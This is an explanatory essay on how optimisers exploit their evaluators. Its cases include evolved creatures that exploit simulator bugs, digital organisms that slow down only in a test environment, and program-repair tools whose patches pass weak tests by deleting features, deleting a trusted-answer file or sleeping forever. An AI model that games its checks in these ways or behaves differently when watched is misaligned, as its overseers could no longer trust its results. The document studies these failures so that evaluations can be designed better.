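The proof starts with a network that fails on some list of numbers, leaving, for example, a 7 ahead of a 4. The next step is to replace each number in the original list with 1 if it is greater than 4 and with 0 otherwise. This replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so each comparator outputs the replaced versions of the numbers it output before. The network therefore leaves a 1 where the 7 was and a 0 where the 4 was, so it fails on a sequence of 0s and 1s. This means that a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts every list of numbers.

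The test has to include all of these sequences. Take a network with three wires and two comparators, the first joining wires 1 and 2 and the second joining wires 2 and 3. It correctly sorts seven of the eight sequences of 0s and 1s, but turns 110 into 101. The network would pass a test that left out 110, yet it fails to sort two of the six possible orders of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A third comparator, again joining wires 1 and 2, makes the network correct.

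### Test cases that evolve

In the 1960s, computer scientists competed to find the smallest sorting network for 16 inputs. Bose and Nelson conjectured in 1962 that their network of 65 comparators was the smallest possible, but others had lowered the record three times by 1969. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to match these results by simulating evolution on a computer with 65,536 processors.

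Each candidate network had between 60 and 120 comparators. Most of the best known networks begin with the same 32 comparators, so Hillis started every candidate with those and filled in the rest at random. Each network's score was the percentage of a random sample of test cases it sorted correctly. The higher-scoring half of the population bred, each network with one near it on a two-dimensional grid. Hillis ran populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, and the best correct network had 65 comparators.

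Hillis identified two sources of waste. The population tended to settle on a few reasonable designs that it could not improve without first making them worse. After the first few generations, almost every surviving network could also sort most of the test cases, so their scores barely differed.

To deal with both problems, Hillis evolved the test cases as well. Each place on the grid now held a network and a "parasite", a set of 10 to 20 test cases. The network's score depended on how many of those cases it sorted, and the parasite's score was the number the network got wrong. When many networks shared a flaw, test cases that exposed it multiplied, and the flawed design lost its advantage. Each network also needed only a few tests per generation, so the runs were faster.

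| Network for 16 inputs | Comparators |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis, without evolving test cases | 65 |
| Hillis, with evolving test cases | 61 |

Hillis reports that runs with evolving tests were consistently better and faster than runs with fixed scoring. The runs with evolving tests also continued for tens of thousands of generations, which may explain part of the gain. But the runs with fixed scoring usually got stuck after a few hundred generations, which suggests that extra time would not have helped them much.

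The evolved tests guided the search but did not prove the result correct. The zero-one principle makes a proof possible, because anyone can run the finished network on all 65,536 sequences of zeros and ones. No comparable test exists for whether a network is the smallest possible. Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* still lists Green's 60 comparators as the best known size for 16 inputs, with a proven lower bound of 55. Evolution has done better on 13 inputs. In 1995 Hugues Juillé used it to find a network with 45 comparators, which is still the smallest known.

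### Winners shaped by unusual tests

Tests that evolve to be difficult can become unrepresentative. Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, measured this on a larger version of the majority problem. They used a cellular automaton made of a ring of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. All the cells update together by the same rule, which looks only at a cell and its three neighbours on each side. Within 320 steps, the rule has to fill the ring with 1s if most cells started as 1s, and with 0s otherwise.

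In each generation, Pagie and Mitchell scored each rule on nine of the 2¹⁴⁹ possible starting strings. Evolution usually found a shortcut first, called a "block-expanding" rule. Such a rule fills the ring with 0s unless the string contains a long run of 1s, in which case the 1s spread to fill the ring. Long runs of 1s are more common when 1s are in the majority, so these rules give the right answer on 55% to 72% of random strings. Better rules, called particle strategies, combine information from across the ring through interactions between larger patterns, and typically score 72% or more.

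When Pagie and Mitchell drew the test strings at random, only 2 of 100 runs produced a particle strategy. The proportion of 1s in these strings was spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so many were lopsided and easy to classify, and block-expanding rules scored fairly well. When the strings evolved alongside the rules, 86 of 100 runs produced a particle strategy. The evolved strings contained what Pagie and Mitchell call deceptive blocks, such as a long run of 1s in a string of mostly 0s, and block-expanding rules misclassified these strings.

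In a third set of runs, only the proportion of 1s in each test string could evolve, and the computer arranged the bits at random. This prevented deceptive blocks from building up, and particle strategies evolved in only 23 runs. But the best particle rules in those runs were right on 80% of random strings on average, compared with 76% for those tested on fully evolved strings. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the rules tested on fully evolved strings had adapted to those peculiar strings and so did somewhat worse on ordinary ones.

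In earlier attempts to evolve the strings, the test population had alternated between strings with mostly 0s and strings with mostly 1s, and the rules had followed by always answering 0 and then always answering 1. To counteract this, Pagie and Mitchell placed both populations on a grid and gave a test string more credit for defeating a rule if the string had a clear majority of 0s or 1s.

### Goals that change but share parts

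Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, varied the goal instead of the test inputs. They evolved circuits with four inputs and scored them on all 16 combinations, so no combination went untested. They wanted to know how quickly a population that had evolved for one goal could adapt to another.

The circuits consisted of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. One population always had the same goal, G1. For another, the goal changed every 20 generations among these three:

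- G1 = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)
- G2 = (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z)
- G3 = (x XOR y) OR (w EQ z)

XOR returns 1 when its two inputs differ, and EQ returns 1 when they are the same. Every goal therefore combines two comparisons with an OR.

Kashtan and Alon had already found in 2005 that goals of this kind produce modular circuits. The circuits that evolved under changing goals had one part for each of the two comparisons and a third for the OR. Circuits that evolved under a fixed goal had no such parts, even though the goal can be divided in the same way.

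Parter and colleagues then switched the goal and recorded the population's best score in each generation, over 30 simulations. Populations that had evolved under changing goals often adapted within one generation, with one or two mutations, although switching from G1 to G2 reverses 8 of the 16 correct outputs. Those that had evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. In one circuit, two positions in the genome acted as switches for the recurring goals.

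That experiment used goals the population had encountered before, so memory alone could have explained the result. Parter and colleagues therefore tested new goals of the same form, in which one function of x and y and another of w and z feed into a third. The populations adapted quickly to these as well, even when one of the component functions was new to them. They had no advantage on randomly chosen goals, which lacked this shared structure, and adapted to them as slowly as the fixed-goal populations or more slowly.

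When the goal is fixed, the score does not reward modularity. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular designs are far more numerous and usually score better, so evolution drifts towards them even from a modular start. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, evolution under a fixed goal much like G1 produced a non-modular circuit that made no errors and used 11 gates, the fewest that can do the job. However, fixed-goal circuits of this kind are slow to adapt when the goal changes.

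Penalising connections, like changing the goal, can produce modules. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* describes networks evolved to solve logic problems that divide into separate parts. Separate modules evolved in nearly every trial when the score included a penalty for connections, but almost never when it counted performance alone.

### How many random tests are enough

If designers draw their tests at random, they can calculate how many they need. Anselm Blumer and colleagues published the following bound in 1987, under the name of Occam's razor:

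m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of tests, |H| is the number of different designs the optimiser could return, ε is the error rate the designers want to rule out, and δ is the risk they accept that the guarantee fails. If a design passes all m tests, with probability at least 1 − δ it is wrong on less than a fraction ε of inputs.

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Call a design bad if it is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that it passes one random test is at most 1 − ε, so the chance that it passes m independent tests is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm).
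2. There are at most |H| bad designs, so the chance that any of them passes is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
3. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

Suppose 1,000 bits describe each design, so that |H| = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and ln|H| is about 693.1. If ε and δ are both 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and m is 697.8/0.01, or about 69,800 tests. This is far smaller than the number of designs because m grows only with the logarithm of |H|. Reducing δ to one in a million, for greater confidence, adds only about 920 tests. Greater accuracy requires many more, since reducing ε to 0.001 multiplies the total by ten.

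The bound covers every design in H at once, so the optimiser can use the same 69,800 tests in every generation and search by any method. If designs were 100 bits long, about 7,400 tests would be enough, which is one reason to prefer small circuits. Gordon reports that Iwata and colleagues improved the generalisation of evolved pattern recognisers by favouring small circuits. However, the bound depends on the number of possible designs, so about 7,400 tests would also be enough for any list of 2¹⁰⁰ designs fixed in advance, whatever their length.

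Because the bound allows for the worst case, it can require far more tests than necessary. There are 2³⁸⁴ possible functions from the multiplier's 64 inputs to six output bits, so the bound requires about 17,300 random tests to rule out an error on even one input with 99% confidence. Testing each of the 64 inputs once would be enough.

The guarantee also holds only if the designers draw the tests independently and at random from the conditions in which they will use the design. Neither Hillis's evolved test cases nor the five chips that Thompson kept at the limits of their operating conditions meet this requirement. A design that passes 69,800 tests drawn from one set of conditions may still fail often in another.

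The other main assumption is that candidates cannot tamper with the evaluator. The first step of the derivation assumes that a bad design fails each test with probability at least ε, but a bad program that can read the correct answers may fail less often.

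## Creatures and robots evolved in simulation

A simulator can follow a logic gate's truth table exactly but can only approximate the physics of a moving body. When researchers evolve creatures or robot controllers in simulation, the simulator is part of the test, so a candidate can score well because of either an error in the simulated physics or a gap in the fitness function.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (journal version 2020) collects many such cases. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for stories of evolution surprising them. From 90 submissions, they selected 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The anecdotes fall into four categories: fitness functions that failed to capture what the experimenter wanted, candidates that exploited unknown bugs, results that exceeded expectations, and results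 that resembled something in biology.

The anecdotes show that surprises happen and how, but not how often. The organisers asked for surprises and chose among them, and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Ordinary papers have the opposite bias, because researchers tend to report the final successful experiment and leave out earlier failures. The collection's conclusion that surprise is common is plausible, but confirming it would take something like the survey of researchers it proposes.

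Sims, Krcah, Feldt and Ofria co-authored the collection and supplied first-hand accounts of their cases, which follow. Thompson, whose circuit the collection misdescribes, was not a co-author.

### Sims's fallers and swimmers

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the networks that controlled their joints. He wanted creatures that walked, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over instead of walking. When a rigid tower topples, its centre of mass moves sideways by about half its height, so taller towers score higher. Some creatures added a somersault to travel further. Growing tall is a much simpler change than evolving legs and a controller to coordinate them.

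Sims fixed this by letting each creature fall before scoring began. The simulator first ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled at its lowest height. Later runs produced creatures that crawled, hopped or moved like inchworms.

The swimmers exploited errors in the simulator, which originally used Euler's method. This method advances time in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The errors are small for slow motion but can add energy to fast motion. For a weight on an ideal spring, whose energy should never change, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is the rate of oscillation and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by 1% in 100 steps. If the spring oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows by 170% in the same number of steps. Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small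 body parts rapidly, and the energy from the errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Some of his jumpers exploited a different bug, which threw them into the air when they knocked two corners of their own bodies together.

Sims patched these faults. The published version of his simulator uses a more accurate method that estimates the error at each step and adjusts the step length. The creatures that evolved in it swam with paddles, flippers and snake-like bodies.

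### Krcah's jumpers

Peter Krcah later evolved creatures for jumping, in a different simulator. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well while standing still, because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so a motionless tower gained nothing. Some of the new winners scored nearly ten times as well as the earlier jumpers, but Krcah saw that they weren't jumping either. They had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air as they turned over.

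*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* does not report another fix to the score. The second score failed because it measured the height of one particular block, which a creature could raise by turning upside down. Scoring the height of whichever part is lowest at each moment would have prevented this, because the head stays near the ground while the foot rises. Sims appears to have used this measure for his own jumpers.

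### Feldt's aircraft brake

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake planes landing on an aircraft carrier. An incoming plane hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Programs scored well if they stopped the plane with little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

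He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The winning programs created a force so large that the simulator could not store it. The value rolled over to zero, much as a six-digit mileage counter does after 999,999. A force of zero meant no stress, so a disastrous landing received a perfect score. The published account doesn't describe a fix. Once someone knew about the loophole, rejecting any run in which a number overflowed would have closed it.

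### Ofria's digital organisms

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and therefore replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study how populations become robust to harmful mutations. Improving replication rates would have complicated the study, so he tried to block every mutation that raised them. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the new organism alone in a separate test environment to see how fast it copied itself. The system then deleted any mutant that outpaced its parent.

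Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment. A mutation that halts the program on those inputs spreads because it protects any accompanying mutations that speed up replication. The organisms don't need to be aware that they are being tested for this to happen.

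Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of skipping it during the test, and if it passed, it could still benefit from the task later.

Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Slowing down in a separate test no longer helped organisms survive, because Ofria was now monitoring the replication that made them spread.

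In other experiments, randomisation is enough. Kai Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored most of their sensory inputs. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by eating every other item. Putting the items in random order solved the problem.

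### Noise and the reality gap

Even a simulator with no bugs leaves things out. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a controller's scores in the two. The performance gap can be small even if the simulator is inaccurate, provided the controller is robust to the inaccuracies. (It is also zero for a controller that fails equally in both, so it is only informative alongside the scores themselves.)

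A natural way to make controllers robust is to add noise to the simulation. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. They evolved controllers for two tasks in a simulator with no noise, the level of noise they had measured on the robot, or double that level. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, then loaded the controllers onto the real robot and scored out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

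| Noise in simulation | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking a light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and averaged over only five runs, but some of the failures are easy to explain. One controller evolved without noise circled the simulated room with turns of exactly ninety degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off course and hit objects on the side where its network was blind.

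A light-seeker evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. It relied on the noise to move forward. The robot had one sensor on each side, and each drove the wheel on the other side. When it faced the light, both readings were just too weak to drive the wheels. In the simulator, noise occasionally raised both readings together, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot mostly jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

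### Jakobi's method

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed a way to stop controllers from relying on things that are true only in the simulator.

1. Choose the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the behaviour needs, and model them.
2. Treat everything else in the simulator as unreliable. Vary it at random from one trial to the next, so widely that a controller can't use it and still do well on every trial.
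3. Vary the modelled interactions slightly too, by enough to cover the likely errors in the model.

Each controller's score is its average over several trials. The variation has to occur between trials because a controller can come to depend on noise that is always present, as the light-seeker did. Jakobi warns that the hardest part is noticing the accidental features. He also warns that with too much variation, no good controller will evolve.

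He tried the method on a robot that hung from a gantry at the University of Sussex and saw through a camera. The robot had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and ignore a white square. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for this task on the robot itself, which took about 36 hours. Those controllers were about 80% reliable under certain lighting and failed completely under a set of lamps flashing at different rates.

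Jakobi modelled only the robot's movement and the brightness of camera pixels that pointed at the walls. On a scale of 0 to 15, pixels pointing at a white shape returned 14 to 15, and pixels pointing at bare wall returned 0 to 13. The way values varied within those ranges changed from trial to trial. Pixels pointing at the floor or ceiling could return any value, so a controller that used them would be unreliable. Jakobi also made small random changes to the motors, the camera angle and the positions of the shapes' corners to allow for errors in the model.

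The search ran for 6,000 generations in about 12 hours, but would have taken more than three years on the real robot. Jakobi then ran one evolved controller 200 times on the gantry under the flashing lamps. It succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. In three of the five failures it ran out of time.

This is strong evidence that the controller worked outside the simulator, but the result is not directly comparable with the earlier 80% because Jakobi also changed the type of network and the genetic algorithm. Jakobi made these changes because the original design had failed to evolve reliable controllers in the new simulation.

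In a second experiment, a Khepera robot had to remember which side of a corridor a light had shone from and turn that way at a T-junction. The simulator used two straight corridors instead of a junction, and randomised the sensor readings wherever this would have made a difference. The evolved controller succeeded in all 60 real trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, which was narrower than any in the simulation (13 to 23 cm).

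### Randomised simulators today

Robotics researchers now use a similar approach called domain randomisation, mostly with neural networks trained by gradient methods or reinforcement learning. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes two kinds. Visual randomisation varies features such as lighting, textures and backgrounds, and dynamics randomisation varies physical properties such as mass and friction. Random textures correspond roughly to Jakobi's second step, and small changes in mass to his third.

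*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that Tobin and colleagues introduced the visual version of domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulation during training, in 2017. They trained a detector entirely on synthetic images, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2019 OpenAI automatically widened the range of random variations as its controller improved, and a robot hand trained this way manipulated a real Rubik's Cube.

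Randomisation still depends on someone choosing what to vary. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this limit applies even to methods that set the ranges automatically. Jie Tan and colleagues varied the simulated dynamics for a four-legged robot, but they also had to improve the simulator's model of the motors before the controller would work on the hardware. Other researchers now correct the simulator with recordings from the real robot, or train controllers that infer the real conditions from recent experience and adapt.

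Transfer from simulation to real robots now works well for walking and flying. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot whose controller took under four minutes to train for flat ground and about twenty for rough ground, and a humanoid that walked outdoors without training in the real world. Racing drones trained in simulation, with corrections from real flights, have beaten human champions.

Results are weaker where contact is complicated or objects change shape. In a 2018 experiment with cloth, a controller trained in a randomised simulator succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest real task, but only about 40% on diagonal folding and 47% on hanging. Later methods have done better on some cloth tasks, though the experiments differ too much to rank the methods. He and Xu judge that transfer from simulation to reality is roughly as advanced for touch as it was for vision in 2018.

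One navigation system trained on 2.5 billion simulated frames almost always reached its goal in the simulator but did not transfer to the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that controllers can score well by "abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases". They list integration methods and contact models among the sources of error, and Sims's creatures exploited errors in both.

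Independent confirmation is also scarce. He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 papers on robot learning, including work on other kinds of transfer, and found no independent replication that met their definition. They chose the papers for relevance, so their finding does not describe the whole field. Still, the teams that built the systems reported most of the success rates above.

### Cheats, bugs and inventions

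Many of these winning solutions seem like cheating, as when a repair algorithm made a sorting program pass its tests by having it always return an empty list. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* advises researchers to look for ways a candidate could exploit their design decisions, and to watch what it does instead of trusting its score. Krcah's scores, for example, looked like a tenfold improvement until he watched the creatures and saw that they were somersaulting.

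The same search can help find bugs. Feldt's work on the brake gave him ideas for using evolution to test software, which researchers later recognised as important early work. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, an evolved player found a bug that raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

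Finding a bug does not guarantee a usable simulator. William Punch and a group of physicists used simulated evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the winning arrangement had all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model, but the next winner broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Other surprising solutions, like the evolved radio, look more like inventions. Babak Hodjat's system produced a program for routing signals that seemed too small to work. His team tested it on every possible input, expecting to find a fault, but it handled them all correctly. It was small because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated its rules, so it might not work on other software.

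Another program had to follow a trail of food without stepping past the end, which it could not sense. It got a perfect score by counting its steps. Lehman and colleagues call this an elegant, legitimate solution. They are right about that trail, but if the count is fixed, as their description implies, the program would stop in the wrong place on a trail of a different length.

The strongest example of a robust invention comes from physical robots. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook design connects each light sensor to the opposite wheel and steers with small corrections, but many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light. Spinning was easier for evolution to find because far more settings produce it. It also worked at speeds where the textbook design could not react in time, coped better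 with differences between individual robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

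## Program repairs judged by a test suite

In automated program repair, an optimiser edits a faulty program until it passes a test suite, usually one that the program's developers wrote for their own use. The evaluator can run each candidate program directly, which avoids the errors a simulator can introduce when it misrepresents a robot. The goal is to remove the bug without breaking anything else, but most test suites check only part of this.

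### How GenProg repairs a program

The best-known repair system, GenProg, dates from 2009 and repairs C programs. Its developers, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, recall in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025) that using tests in place of a formal specification was controversial at the time. Using tests also let GenProg work on ordinary existing software, which rarely has a formal specification.

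GenProg starts with a program and two kinds of tests: those the program fails, which expose the bug, and those it passes, which represent behaviour to preserve. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) describe the procedure in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*:

1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements they execute. The suspects are statements that run only in failing tests, or in both failing and passing ones.
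2. It creates a population of random patches. Each patch deletes a suspect statement, or adds or substitutes one copied from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg never writes a new statement, on the assumption that logic with a bug in one place is probably correct in another.
3. It applies each patch and runs the tests. The score is a weighted count of the tests passed.
4. It selects patches by score, recombines and mutates them, and returns to step 3 until one passes every test or time runs out. It then trims any edits that the winner does not need.

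Some of GenProg's first repairs to pass their tests were absurd. Weimer (2013), another of its developers, described several in a talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. One early task was to repair a small web server that attackers could exploit through POST requests, which send data to a server. The suite had only five tests, and GenProg passed them by removing support for POST. When the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

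The sorting program that always returned an empty list came from a trial at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The tests checked only that the output was in order, and an empty list is in order. Here too, more tests led to a better repair. In another trial, the tests compared the program's output with a file of trusted answers. GenProg's winning program deleted that file and output nothing. A check for infinite loops measured processor use, and another program got past it by sleeping forever.

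Weimer suggested checking each test to see whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. The talk also gave the rule of thumb that a repair is only as good as the technique or the test suite, whichever is worse. For the web server and the sorting program, the test suite limited the quality of the repairs.

### Reported repairs and real ones

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source C programs for $8 each. Two later systems used the same collection of bugs. RSRepair, which tries random edits instead of evolving them, reportedly fixed all 24 bugs its developers selected, and AE, which searches without randomness, reportedly fixed 54 of the 105.

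In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the published patches and checked whether each patch that passed also fixed the bug. They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality.

| System | Bugs reportedly fixed | Bugs with a patch that passed the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
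|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | (new system) | 27 of 105 | 3 |

GenProg's fall from 55 bugs to 18 came from faults in the evaluator. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited normally and ignored its output. For the programming language php, the script that ran the tests was written in php and ran on the patched version. A patch that crashed php therefore crashed the script too, and the evaluator discarded the part of the exit code that recorded the crash. Weimer had already mentioned this fault in the 2013 talk. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 failed tests they had supposedly passed, and all 304 were for libtiff or php.

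The fall from 18 bugs to 2 came from gaps in the tests. Of GenProg's 110 patches that actually passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to deleting one piece of code or making a function or program stop early. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature satisfied the whole suite. In libtiff, a check for oversized numbers sometimes triggered when it should not have. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code.

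An earlier study found that developers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human ones with less effort. Qi and colleagues note that this is less surprising if most of the patches just remove something. The study's questions did not reveal that the patches were wrong.

Kali matched or beat the other systems with a much simpler search. It deletes a line or block, forces a condition to always be true or false, or makes a function return early. This gave it fewer than 1,700 candidates per bug, compared with tens of thousands for the others. For two of the three bugs Kali fixed correctly, the developers' fix also only deleted an "if" statement. Qi and colleagues do not recommend using Kali to fix bugs. However, its wrong patches often changed the same line or function as the developers' fix, so they can show a programmer where to look.

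Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues fixed the evaluator, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and repeated the runs that had produced those patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. When the researchers added two more tests, it found no patches at all.

They offer two explanations. The first is that GenProg may have had no correct patch to find, since it can only rearrange existing statements. SPR, a later system with a richer set of edits, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could express only three of those. The second is that the score was coarse. For most of the bugs, the unpatched program failed only one test, so no partial repair could score higher. Thompson's early searches for a tone discriminator had failed under a similarly coarse score. By Weimer's rule of thumb, the limiting factor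 was now the repair technique.

### Independent tests

Smith and colleagues, including GenProg co-creator Claire Le Goues, judged patches with held-out tests. Their dataset, IntroClass, contains 998 faulty homework submissions from an introductory course, each an attempt at one of six short C programs. Each of the six has two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and most of the other came from KLEE, a tool that generated inputs to exercise every branch of a model solution.

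GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) each ran 62,240 times, using the instructor's tests to search for patches. The patches were evaluated on held-out tests generated by KLEE. Both tools found patches for more than half of the faulty programs, and the median patch from each passed 75% of the held-out tests. RSRepair often made programs worse when they had already passed most of their tests.

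Smith and colleagues also varied how many of the instructor's tests the tools could use, from a quarter to all of them. Patches made with more tests did better on the held-out suite, but the number of tests explained little of the variation between patches. The source of the tests mattered more. When the tools used KLEE's tests and the instructor's were held out, patches that had passed all of KLEE's tests did much worse on the instructor's.

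One assignment, to return the median of three numbers, shows why. KLEE's suite had six tests, and the second number was smaller than the first in only one of them, with inputs 2, 0 and 1. The correct answer there is 1, the third number. One of GenProg's patches added a rule that usually returns the third number when the second is smaller than the first. It passes all six tests, but for 8, 6 and 2 it returns 2 instead of 6. A run with a different random seed found another patch, which returns the third number only when no earlier condition applies. This patch is right for every input, but the six tests cannot be used to distinguish it from the first because both patches pass them all. Smith and colleagues call the second program's checks for equal numbers incorrect, but when two of three numbers are equal, the median is always the repeated one.

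The students overfitted too. While working, they could see how many of the instructor's tests they passed but not what the tests were, and their final programs often failed some of KLEE's tests. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the students' fixes and the tools' patches. The students were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional developers.

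### Real bugs in Java

The programs in IntroClass are tiny, and Qi and colleagues had studied only one collection of C bugs. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) checked whether the problem was more general. They used 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in widely used Java programs with modern test suites. They ran Java versions of GenProg and Kali, as well as Nopol, which repairs faulty conditions by solving logical constraints.

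The three tools produced 84 patches for 47 bugs. One researcher compared each patch with the developers' fix and reviewed the verdict with a colleague. This took more than ten full days of work. They counted a patch as correct if it was identical or equivalent in meaning to the developers' fix. They judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect, and left 12 undecided because they lacked the expertise or remained unsure. Even if all 12 are correct, nearly three-quarters of the patches that passed the tests were wrong.

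Some of the wrong patches worked only for inputs like those in the tests. For example, if the failing test used a 2×2 matrix, a patch might work only for matrices of that size. Others removed behaviour that no test covered. The Java version of Kali produced patches that passed the tests for 22 bugs, but only one of them was correct. Martinez and colleagues used it mainly to detect weak test suites, because if a program still passes after code is removed, the tests do not specify what that code should do. They concluded that 21 of the bugs were underspecified by their tests.

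Researchers can also overfit their tools to a collection of bugs. Most repair researchers had evaluated their work on a collection called Defects4J. In *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*, Durieux, Madeiral and colleagues (2019) ran 11 tools on Defects4J and four other collections. The tools found patches for 47% of the bugs in Defects4J, but only 10% to 30% in the others. Tuning to Defects4J could explain the difference, though its bugs may also be easier to patch. These figures count every patch that passed the tests, whether or not it was correct.

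### Choosing among patches that pass

A repair tool that stopped at the first patch to pass the tests would often be right if correct patches were common. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) measured how common they are. They studied 69 of the 105 C bugs, leaving out 36 that were deliberate changes to a program's behaviour. For 45 of the 69, none of the search spaces they tried contained a correct patch. For the other 24, the search spaces usually contained at most one or two correct patches, and hundreds or even a thousand times as many wrong patches that passed. For php, whose suite has about ten times as many tests as any other program's, the ratio of wrong patches that passed to correct ones was only in the tens.

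Allowing more kinds of edits meant that the tools could generate correct patches for more bugs, but they often found fewer correct patches. The extra candidates took time to test, and more wrong patches passed the test suite before the search reached a correct one.

The order in which a tool tries patches therefore matters a great deal. Long and Rinard's Prophet learns from past human fixes what successful patches tend to look like and tries similar ones first. Its search space contained correct patches for 19 of the 69 bugs, and for 15 of these the first patch to pass was correct. For SPR, which searches the same space but orders patches by hand-written rules, the first patch to pass was correct for 11. Both tools used the same test suite, so Prophet's better result came from its learned preference for certain patches.

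Preferring small patches does not have the same effect. Deleting a line is already about as small as a patch can be. Smith and colleagues compared GenProg's patches before and after it trimmed unnecessary edits, and found no difference in how much they overfitted.

### Generating more tests

A computer can generate thousands of new test inputs, but it usually can't determine the correct outputs. *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) describes Opad, a system that doesn't need them. Opad randomly changes existing test inputs and checks only for crashes and memory errors, which are faults whatever the correct output is. It rejects a patch if the patched program does worse on any test than the original faulty program.

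Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches, or 75%. However, 238 of the rejected patches were SPR's patches for a single bug in libtiff. Without them, Opad rejected 83 of 189, or 44%.

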